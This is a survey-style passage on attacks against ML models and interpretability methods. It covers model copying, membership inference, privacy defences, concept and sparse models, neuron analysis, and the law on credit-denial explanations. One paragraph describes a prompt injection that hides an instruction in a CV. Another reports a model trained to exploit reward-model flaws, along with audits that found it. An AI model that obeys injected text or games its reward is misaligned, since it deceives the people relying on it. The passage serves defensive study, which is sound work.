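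In a decision tree, the smallest change that reverses a decision ends right at a threshold. A counterfactual explanation that requires the least change from an applicant is therefore also the most useful to someone copying the model. One such explanation can reveal a threshold for card use, whereas an attacker without explanations needs about ten yes-or-no answers to locate it to within 0.1 percentage points, halving the range each time. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that uses these minimal changes to rebuild trees and whole tree ensembles, so that the copy gives the same answer as the original for every input.

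Explanations can also expose people's private data. If a hospital's model explains a prediction by showing the five most similar past patients, it discloses their records unless the hospital hides the details. In 2021 Reza Shokri and colleagues found that explanations based on a neural network's gradients can reveal whether a case was in its training data.

### Finding out who was in the data

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, and membership inference uses this to infer whether a record was in the training data. The attacker trains similar models with and without the target record, measures their confidence on it, and checks which group the real model's confidence more closely matches.

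Tabular foundation models are easy to attack because the labelled rows are part of their input for every prediction. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) attacked TabPFN on five datasets. An attacker who could see the probabilities identified 9.9% of the people in the data, while wrongly flagging 1% of the people who were not. An attacker who could also insert rows identified 75.4% at the same false positive rate.

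How much the attacker learns depends on what share of the candidates are in the data. If half of 1,000 candidates are in the data, the 9.9% attack correctly identifies about 50 and wrongly flags five. If only ten are in the data, it correctly identifies one and wrongly flags ten.

Some people are at much greater risk than average. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on each record in a maternal health dataset. For the most exposed record, it was right almost 100% of the time against both TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2. A low average risk therefore doesn't mean that someone with an unusual record is safe. *Tab-MIA* (2025) found that language models trained on tables leak in a similar way.

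### Protections and their costs

| Protection | What it hinders | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Copying, membership inference, black-box evasion | Slows honest bulk users; attackers can open more accounts |
| Coarser outputs | Copying, membership inference | Users lose detail; copying from decisions still works |
| Input checks | Impossible or incomplete records | Some honest applicants need manual review; plausible lies get through |
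| Anomaly monitoring | Bursts of similar queries, strange inputs | False alarms; patient attackers blend in |
| Data provenance | Poisoning, tampered software | Record-keeping; approved sources can still supply bad data |
| Robust training | Evasion or poisoning | More computing and usually lower accuracy |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference, reconstruction of records | Lower accuracy, especially with little data; no protection against copying |
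| Red-team tests | Any weakness the testers find and repair | Skilled staff; covers only the attacks they try |

Access limits work best for complicated models. At ten queries a day from a single account, copying a logistic model with 23 features would take three days, while copying the BigML tree, which requires 1,150 queries, would take almost four months.

Rounding probabilities to whole percentages also has a limited effect. A reported 40% still determines the log-odds to within about 0.02, although a reported 99% could correspond to log-odds anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3. An attacker can therefore choose queries that return probabilities well away from 0% and 100%.

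Input checks take little effort by comparison. Refusing to score applications that lack a recent repayment status would have fixed the weakness in Hall's model. Checking stated incomes against tax records makes lying about them harder, whatever model the lender uses.

Adversarial training adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data. When Djilani and colleagues did this with the labelled rows given to a foundation model, the model's recall under attack on the credit data rose from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. An adversarially trained STG reached 81.5%, which is higher than the ordinary STG's recall before any attack. The adversarially trained STG must therefore flag more people, but recall doesn't show how many of them are false alarms.

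A developer can defend against poisoning by screening out training rows that lower accuracy, but this may also remove rows from honest customers with unusual histories. Another defence is to split the data into, say, 100 parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. One false row affects only one model, so an attacker needs at least ten false rows to overturn a vote of 60 to 40. However, each model learns from only 1% of the data.

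### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a program releases. A randomised program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs S,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. If it is zero, ε limits how far the output can shift an attacker's beliefs. An attacker who starts with a 50% belief that someone is in the data can reach at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.995% when ε is 10. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release, which guarantees almost nothing in the worst case, though real attacks may be much less successful than the bound allows.

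Programs achieve this by adding noise. For example, a lender can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε to a count before publishing it. At ε = 0.1 that is ten people, which hardly matters for a count of the 6,636 defaulters in the Taiwan data but would badly distort a count of 15. The usual method for training a model privately limits each record's influence on every update and adds noise to the updates.

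Wahdany and colleagues instead divide the private rows among many copies of TabPFN, which vote on labels for invented rows. They add noise to the votes and release only the invented rows with their labels. Accuracy averaged over the two classes was 76.7% without privacy, 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1, where guessing gives 50%. The datasets had only 748 to 5,404 rows, and the loss of accuracy should be smaller with more data. On the one dataset for which they plot membership inference, the attack was close to guessing even at ε = 10.

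Alrawajfeh and colleagues built the noise into a foundation model, PrivTab, which learned to predict despite the noise by training on artificial tables. On 33 datasets, it beat private logistic regression and a private neural network at moderate to strong privacy levels, and the neural network matched it only when privacy was weak. Fitting PrivTab took about ten milliseconds per dataset, compared with minutes for the others. They measure privacy with a different parameter, μ. At μ = 0.4, which they class as moderate, an attacker who starts with even odds can guess correctly at most 58% of the time.

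These guarantees hold only if the whole process is private. Averages used to rescale the features and repeated tuning on the private data can both leak information, and software bugs can break the guarantees. Alrawajfeh and colleagues checked part of their proof in Lean, a proof checker, but the check doesn't cover the running program. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend privacy audits, in which testers plant artificial records in the training data and see whether the outputs reveal them.

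### Attacking one's own model

In a red-team test, people try such attacks on their own organisation's system. A bug bounty pays outsiders to try them. Both start from an attacker's goals, whereas tests on random data look for ordinary faults.

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. On the phishing data, Djilani and colleagues more than halved the foundation models' recall under attack by extending the search from 50 rounds to 200. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that defeated 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each one. Testers should therefore know how a defence works and try to get around it.

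Formal verification can prove that no allowed change to a record reverses the model's decision. For a small decision tree, a program can check every leaf the altered record could reach. For large models, the calculation may take too long.

### Are readable models safer?

A readable model helps a lender find out what an attacker could achieve. The applicant whose additive score was 0, a 50% risk of default, got 0.6 points from card use. If the lowest point on the card-use curve is −0.5, someone who can falsify only card use can lower that score by at most 1.1, to a risk of 25%. The lender can read this limit off the curve, but would need a search to find it for boosted trees. Someone who inspects the curves may also notice a poisoned group as a strange dip. Monotonic constraints rule out some absurd attacks, such as lowering one's risk by reporting an extra late payment, but they didn't protect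 Hall's model against blank fields.

On the other hand, anyone can copy a published scorecard without querying it, and applicants can see exactly which threshold to get under. Even if the lender keeps an additive model secret, an attacker who can query it can trace one curve at a time. If the model has 23 features, 1,024 known bins per feature and no pairwise terms, 23,530 queries would be enough to copy it. A small tree can also expose people. If a published leaf covers three customers and shows a 100% default rate, anyone who recognises one of them learns that this customer defaulted.

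The measurements don't show that complexity itself makes a model insecure. Djilani and colleagues compared nine models, none of them easy for a person to read, so their study can't settle the question. But on the credit data, recall under attack ranged from 52.6% to almost zero among the neural networks alone, a wider range than the gap between boosted trees and foundation models. Private logistic regression also performed worse than PrivTab, a far more complex model, at most of the privacy levels tested.

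Secrecy is a weak defence even for black boxes, because an attack developed on one model can work on another. A lender that publishes a readable model gives up some of that protection, but it can compensate by using features that it can verify and that applicants can't easily fake.

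## How far do these methods carry over to neural networks for images and text?

Most of the methods described so far assume that each input means something by itself. A loan officer knows what income is, so they can read a curve or a rule about income. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An image model's inputs are the colour values of single pixels, 150,528 of them for a 224 by 224 photo. A developer could train an additive model with one curve per colour value, but nobody could learn anything from the curve for the red value of pixel 8,000. The model would also be inaccurate, because moving a bird slightly to the left changes thousands of pixel values without changing the species.

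Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas the order of pixels and words matters. An interpretable model for images or text therefore has to learn meaningful parts first, such as a beak or a topic, and then combine them in a way a person can follow.

### Comparing image patches with stored examples

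Prototype networks use pieces of training images as their prototypes. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues published in 2019 and tested on photos of 200 bird species. It classifies a photo roughly as follows.

1. An ordinary image network turns the photo into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. The program compares every patch with stored prototypes, ten per species. Each prototype is a patch from a training photo, such as one bird's red throat.
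3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the photo.
4. A weighted sum of these similarities gives each species a score.

If d is the distance between two lists of numbers and ε is a tiny constant, the similarity is

log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, and a patch at a distance of 1 scores 0.7. A user can see which throat in the training photos the network matched with this one, and how much the match added to the score. ProtoPNet was at most about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes.

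The last step is as readable as a scorecard, but the first is still a black box. The network can represent two patches with similar numbers for reasons a person looking at them would not guess. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes people barely notice, such as image compression, could greatly alter these similarities. The version of TabICL that explains a prediction by pointing to similar patients has the same weakness.

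### Predicting named concepts first

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, give the parts names. One part of the model predicts concepts from the image, and a second part predicts the answer from the concepts alone. Someone has to label the training images with both, and training minimises

loss on the answer + λ × loss on the concepts

Suppose a model grades arthritis from knee X-rays with the formula 1 + 1.5 × bone spurs + 1.0 × narrowed joint. If it gives bone spurs a probability of 0.9 and a narrowed joint 0.2, the grade is 2.55. A radiologist who sees that the "spurs" are a flaw in the image can set that concept to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.2, a correction that changing a single pixel would not achieve.

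This works only if the concepts carry no other information, but they often do. The number for bone spurs can be 0.90 or 0.93, and the model may learn to use the difference to encode something else that helps predict the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that improves its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Such leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so it is easy to miss. One test is to train one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted concepts. If the second predicts the answer better, the predicted concepts contain extra information.

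*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind, task leakage, from leakage between concepts, where the number for one concept also contains information about another. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that either kind makes corrections unreliable. When the radiologist sets bone spurs to 0, any other information in that number is lost too, so the grade may become less accurate even though the correction was right.

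Rounding every concept to yes or no removes much of the hidden information. But the concept list is rarely complete, and according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a strict bottleneck may discard information that the task needs. Some designs therefore add a bypass around the concepts. This recovers accuracy, but the concepts no longer explain the whole answer.

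A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on a scale where zero means that the predicted concepts contain no more information about the answer than the true ones. The standard design scored 0.052 and an energy-based one scored 0.002. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts didn't need to carry extra information about the answer. An auditor should therefore also change the concepts and check whether the answer changes.

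### A language model with named concepts

*From Found to Designed* (2026) observes that developers of language models have only recently begun to build concepts into the model itself. One obstacle was that nobody had a list of concepts for a training set of a trillion tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs made one for Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. A language model wrote nearly 14 million different tags for samples of text. The researchers grouped similar tags, dropped incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training text with these concepts.

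Steerling's score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the unnamed concepts during training to capture what the list leaves out. A user can see which named concepts raised a token's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept while the model generates text, without retraining the model.

Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. We can't tell from that comparison how much the concepts lower performance, because the models also differ in training. Madsen and colleagues' paired experiments on smaller models are more informative. Adding concepts made a small difference to how performance improves with computing power, and the difference did not grow as computing power increased about a thousandfold.

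There is less evidence on readability. For 100 concepts, nine people saw only the words unusually common in text labelled with the concept. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses, 27% were borderline, and the words seemed incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the automatic names fit the words about as well as names people had written, or better. So the names mostly suit the text, but these evaluations don't test whether the model uses each concept as its name suggests.

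The researchers also report that concepts account for a larger share of the predictions in larger models. Their measure adds the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions, then divides by the total including the remainder. If the named concepts contribute 1, the unnamed ones 8 and the remainder 1, the measure is 90%, although named concepts account for only 10% of the prediction.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

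In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI simplified the connections within a model instead of choosing concepts in advance. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, almost every weight is normally non-zero, so each unit affects many others. The researchers set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained non-zero.

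The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks. The circuit for each task was the smallest set of parts found that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task is to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, a component that moves information from one position to another, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections.

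Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. This kind of result is useful for debugging because reading the model revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for.

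These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce leading models. Each circuit also explains only one task. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights can be interpreted across all of a model's text. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for where the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models reliably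 passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training therefore makes more of the weights describable by a short rule, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no such description.

### Saliency maps

Few organisations will retrain a large model to make it readable, so most research deals with ordinary networks after training. The oldest approach is the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that matter most to a prediction. The simplest version gives each pixel the value

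|change in the class score / small change in the pixel|

which is the size of the model's slope at that pixel.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely. Maps made from plain gradients and from a popular method called Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation, which look sharper, barely changed when the later layers were random. They mostly traced the edges in the image, so they would look convincing even for a network that had learned nothing. Attributions did poorly in Adebayo's later studies of planted faults, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement.

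Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models*, found that attribution methods were good enough to reveal biases in simple cases but were of little use to real users in complex ones. Fel suggests that this is because an attribution map shows which part of an image a network relies on but not which features of that part matter. Even if the map is accurate, a highlight on a dog's head could mean that the network relies on the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour of the collar.

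### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers look at the values inside a network to find out what it has detected. Single neurons are the obvious units to study, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to separate these features. It takes the list h of a layer's values, converts it into a much longer list a, and then rebuilds h from a:

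a = max(0, E × h + b), h′ = D × a

E, D and b are learned numbers. Training minimises (h − h′)² + λ × (sum of a). The first term makes the copy accurate, and the second keeps most entries of a at zero. A layer of 4,000 values might become 32,000 features, with 50 active for a given word. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most and name the feature.

The names given to a sparse autoencoder's features are guesses, and its reconstruction of the network's activations is never perfect, so part of the network's behaviour stays unexplained. Sparse autoencoders can also score well on the usual summary measures even on an untrained network with random weights.

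The method also works on tables, where the names given to features are easier to check. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a neural network so that each prediction is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. It then searches for a short rule describing the rows that activate each feature. On a dataset of forest types, the network's F1 score was 0.878, compared with 0.844 for a decision tree and 0.942 for XGBoost. On German credit data, the network only equalled logistic regression, and a user would have to read 19 rules on average to follow one prediction.

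The rules that describe the model's features are post-hoc explanations, although Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable. In census data, the rule for one feature, "female, aged 18 or under, working less than 25 hours a week", covers only 24% of the people who strongly activate that feature. The researchers found no rule for some features that the model uses.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

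In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. One of them, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the best-known early example of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, he now considers that example a misreading. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

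Cammarata attributes the difference partly to better tools and partly to newer designs. He also argues that many neurons that look mixed started with one idea and grew to cover related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single function.

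*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, offers more systematic evidence. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

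*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the Bible, but it adds the name "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so reading one neuron rarely explains an answer.

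These methods are harder to apply to larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. Each neuron may well be readable, but a full explanation of one token would involve far more of them than a person could read. An additive model with thousands of clear curves would have the same problem.

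### Testing a language model with prompts

The debugging methods that only query a model carry over more easily. A weak slice becomes a group of prompts, such as questions in Polish about tax. Since prompts have no columns, developers first have to tag them by topic, language, length or format. They also need a way to grade free text, and grading errors can make a slice look weak when it isn't. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in both English and Polish, but the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the correct English answers and 15% of the correct Polish ones, and never accepts a wrong answer. The measured accuracy is then 85.5% in English and 76.5% in Polish, and the developer will try to fix a weakness in Polish that the model doesn't have.

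Developers test for discrimination by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as a person's name. In 2024, Amit Haim, Alejandro Salinas and Julian Nyarko asked language models for advice about named people, such as how much to offer them for a car. The advice was systematically worse for names associated with women and racial minorities. Including a relevant number in the prompt, such as a reference price, largely removed the gap.

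Changing the name in a prompt corresponds to switching the race column in a table, but a name can also suggest age or class, so testers need many names per group. They also need to repeat each prompt, because a model may give different answers to the same question. They then need to check whether any gap between groups is too large to be due to chance.

Language models are also open to prompt injection, an attack with no close equivalent for models trained on tables. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a line of white text in a CV that tells the model to recommend the candidate. The attack works because the developer's instructions and the outside text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and nothing reliably separates them. It needs no access to the training data, unlike poisoning, and no long series of queries, unlike extraction. Testers can plant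 harmless instructions in documents and count how often the model follows them. Since no filter catches every attack, limiting what the model can do after reading untrusted text, for example by having a person approve every payment, is safer than relying on a filter.

### Finding a planted fault

Some faults appear only in situations that testers don't think of, so researchers have tried to find them by looking inside the model. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough because it is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found internal reasoning that never appears in the output.

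In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score its answers during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams, who weren't told this, then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

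The result is encouraging but weak. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data, which an outside auditor will rarely have. By contrast, on AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 language models with planted behaviours, an automated investigator had the most success with tools that only query the model, especially ones that generate many varied prompts.

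In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, and reported that the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to check a repair. Developers sometimes retrain a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then confirm that it fails questions on the subject. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer relying on the test questions alone would have considered the fault fixed.

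## What happens when the aims conflict, and what does the law require?

A lender that publishes a readable model makes it easier to check but also easier to copy. Conflicts like this are common. Some follow from mathematics, so no method can remove them. Others are specific to one training program or dataset.

### Four conflicts

Differential privacy hides small groups as well as single people. If δ is zero, removing k people changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.35 for three people and about 22,000 for 100. Suppose only three customers, all fishermen, fall behind every winter and catch up every spring. A private program has to produce almost the same model with or without them, because a model that clearly learned their pattern would reveal that they were in the data. This conflict follows from the definition of differential privacy,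 so only weaker privacy or more records of such people would ease it.

Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found a similar effect in practice in 2019. Their model for classifying gender from photographs was less accurate for Black faces than for White ones, and private training widened the gap.

A model that uses few features can also fail small groups. Chang and colleagues measured this by comparing the ordinary EBM with their greedy version. Both models used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

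| Group | People | Increase in log loss with the greedy version |
|---|---|---|
| White | 27,816 | 5.2% |
| Black | 3,124 | 5.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | 5.6% |
| Native American | 311 | 7.1% |
| Other | 271 | 19.1% |

The greedy version was worse for every group, but most of all for the smallest. That group's loss rose from 0.137 to 0.164, which adds only about 0.0002 to the average over all 32,561 people. Preventing that rise would therefore barely lower the average loss, which is what the program minimises. On the Florida criminal records, the greedy version's loss was 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants but 2.3% lower for the 11 Native Americans, though groups this small are weak evidence. The conflict comes from the training method, since a short model can include a feature that matters mainly for a small group if the developer sets the program to search for one.

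Chang and colleagues also removed sex from the ordinary EBM. On the census records, the model's loss rose by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. American lenders are not allowed to score applicants by sex, and this rule could make their models less accurate, especially for women.

Training a model to resist attacks usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary data. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained an image classifier on adversarial examples. Its accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

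Whether accuracy and robustness to attack must conflict depends on the data. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues studied an artificial case in 2018. One feature matches the outcome 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to matter. Many weaker features together predict the outcome almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse their combined prediction by changing each one slightly. They proved that any model's accuracy under attack in this case is at most 19 times its ordinary error rate, so a model that is 99% accurate on ordinary cases is at most 19% accurate under attack. Lenders face a milder version of this conflict if the details that applicants can falsify are also useful for prediction. However, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that pictures of different classes in common image datasets differ by more than the usual attacks can change a picture. A classifier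 that is both accurate and robust could therefore exist for these datasets, but current training methods don't produce one.

Making a model fairer can increase its errors for some people. In 2017 Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared rules for detaining 30% of the Florida defendants before trial. Detaining everyone above a single risk threshold prevented the most violent crime, but it detained Black defendants at a higher rate. They estimated that with equal detention rates for each race, 17% of the people detained would be low-risk and violent crime would rise by 9%. If the risk scores are correct and the groups' risks differ, some harm of this kind is unavoidable, though the amount depends on the data. The scores themselves may also be biased by the use of recorded arrests.

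### Choosing among similar models

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing equally accurate models to find those that are also interpretable and ethically acceptable. It also recommends measuring properties such as fairness and privacy while generating the models, because later corrections tend to be less reliable. In an invented example, a lender has four candidate models.

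| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.822 | 0.74 | 15% |
| B | 0.819 | 0.82 | 18% |
| C | 0.817 | 0.81 | 45% |
| D | 0.800 | 0.86 | 60% |

If the lender will give up at most 0.005 of AUC and wants a ratio of at least 0.80, only B and C qualify. C is much harder to attack than B and only slightly worse in other respects. The conflict between accuracy and the other aims is mild up to C but serious between C and D.

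A search like this weakens privacy because each model trained on the same records reveals a little more about them. Ten models with an ε of 1 each can have a combined ε of 10, so the lender needs a selection method that is itself private.

### Settling the choice inside an organisation

The lender in the example should set its limits before it sees the results, as in any search for a less discriminatory model. These limits should include a minimum performance for each group large enough to measure, because an average would hide losses like those in the census data.

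People who did not build the model should then test it. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve generally expects banks to validate a model before using it. If a bank urgently needs the model before then, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also covers models bought from vendors, even when the vendor withholds the code or data. A bank can still compare such a model's predictions with what later happens.

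The guidance doesn't require a particular kind of explanation. A SHAP list can count as one of the interpretability measures it accepts, and a readable model lets the validator inspect the design directly. Counterfactuals can help test individual cases. None of these replaces comparing predictions with outcomes. Although the guidance isn't enforceable, supervisors can still act on illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance also defines model risk as possible financial harm, so a bank that wants to protect applicants needs its own criteria. The agencies announced in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

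Written records let others check these decisions later. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use, training and test data, performance for different groups and known limits. The card for the lender above should also record which candidates it rejected and why it chose C.

An appeal needs a person who can correct the data and overturn the decision. If they see only the model's score, they will probably repeat its mistake. Appeals can also reveal faults, for example if many successful ones involve the same feature.

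An incident plan names who can switch the model off and what replaces it. If a data feed failed and every repayment status arrived blank, Hall's credit model would treat late payers as low-risk. The lender would need to stop automatic approvals, return to an older scorecard, and find every decision made since the failure.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). A lender can't just tell applicants that they missed a qualifying score or failed its internal standards, according to the regulation, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg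 B adverse action*. Listing the key factors behind a credit score is also not enough, according to the CFPB's official commentary.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB applied these rules to complex models and warned lenders not to rely on its sample checklist when the real reasons aren't on it. The CFPB's website now marks the circular as archived, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself.

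Under the official commentary, a lender can choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with either all applicants or those who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons. In the additive model where late payments add 1.2 points of risk and card use adds 0.6, both measured from the average applicant, late payments are the main reason under the first method. If the averages for people who only just passed are 0.4 for late payments and −0.3 for card use, the applicant differs from them by 0.8 and 0.9, so card use comes first under the second method.

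A readable additive model therefore fits the rule well. A SHAP list extends the same idea to boosted trees, with either group of applicants as the background. The commentary also allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but how this applies to models with strong interactions is unsettled. Conditional SHAP values are risky because they can be nonzero for a feature that the model never used. A counterfactual alone is probably insufficient because it might include only lower card use, the smallest change that would lead to approval, and omit the late payments that contributed more to the refusal.

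### Explaining automated decisions in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It also lets them ask for human intervention and contest the result. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

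In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Giving them an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell them how much different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

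Two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the finance industry how it would apply the ruling. It wrote that a general description would probably not be enough and that the answer must address the individual's case. It also warned that companies could be fined.

The Court's remark about different data supports counterfactuals, but a counterfactual leaves out data the model used that didn't need to change. A SHAP list covers all the features, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that its values don't show what a change would do. Combining the two in plain language is probably safest. Publishing a readable model's formula would not be enough, but the lender could accurately describe how each term affected this customer's score. How much detail is enough remains unsettled.

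Article 13 of the EU's AI Act adds two duties for developers of high-risk systems. They must design the systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and they must supply instructions that describe each system's accuracy and limits. Any of the three kinds of explanation could help a lender interpret a score, but none replaces the instructions. For credit assessment and some other uses, these duties now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, according to National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

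Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a significant decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The explanations must cover the system's role and the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). A SHAP list or a readable model could supply the main elements, and a counterfactual could show what would have changed the decision. The lender would still have to explain the system's role, for example whether an employee could overrule the score. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give this right. Its main effect may therefore be on decisions that a person makes with a model's help, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often don't cover them.

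It is unclear when people can use Article 86. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date remained August 2, 2026, and the amending regulation on EUR-Lex does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But the regulation postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and a lender could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply. The regulation also exempts most high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. It is also unclear whether retraining a credit model on new data counts as such a change.

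### How legal experts judged the explanations

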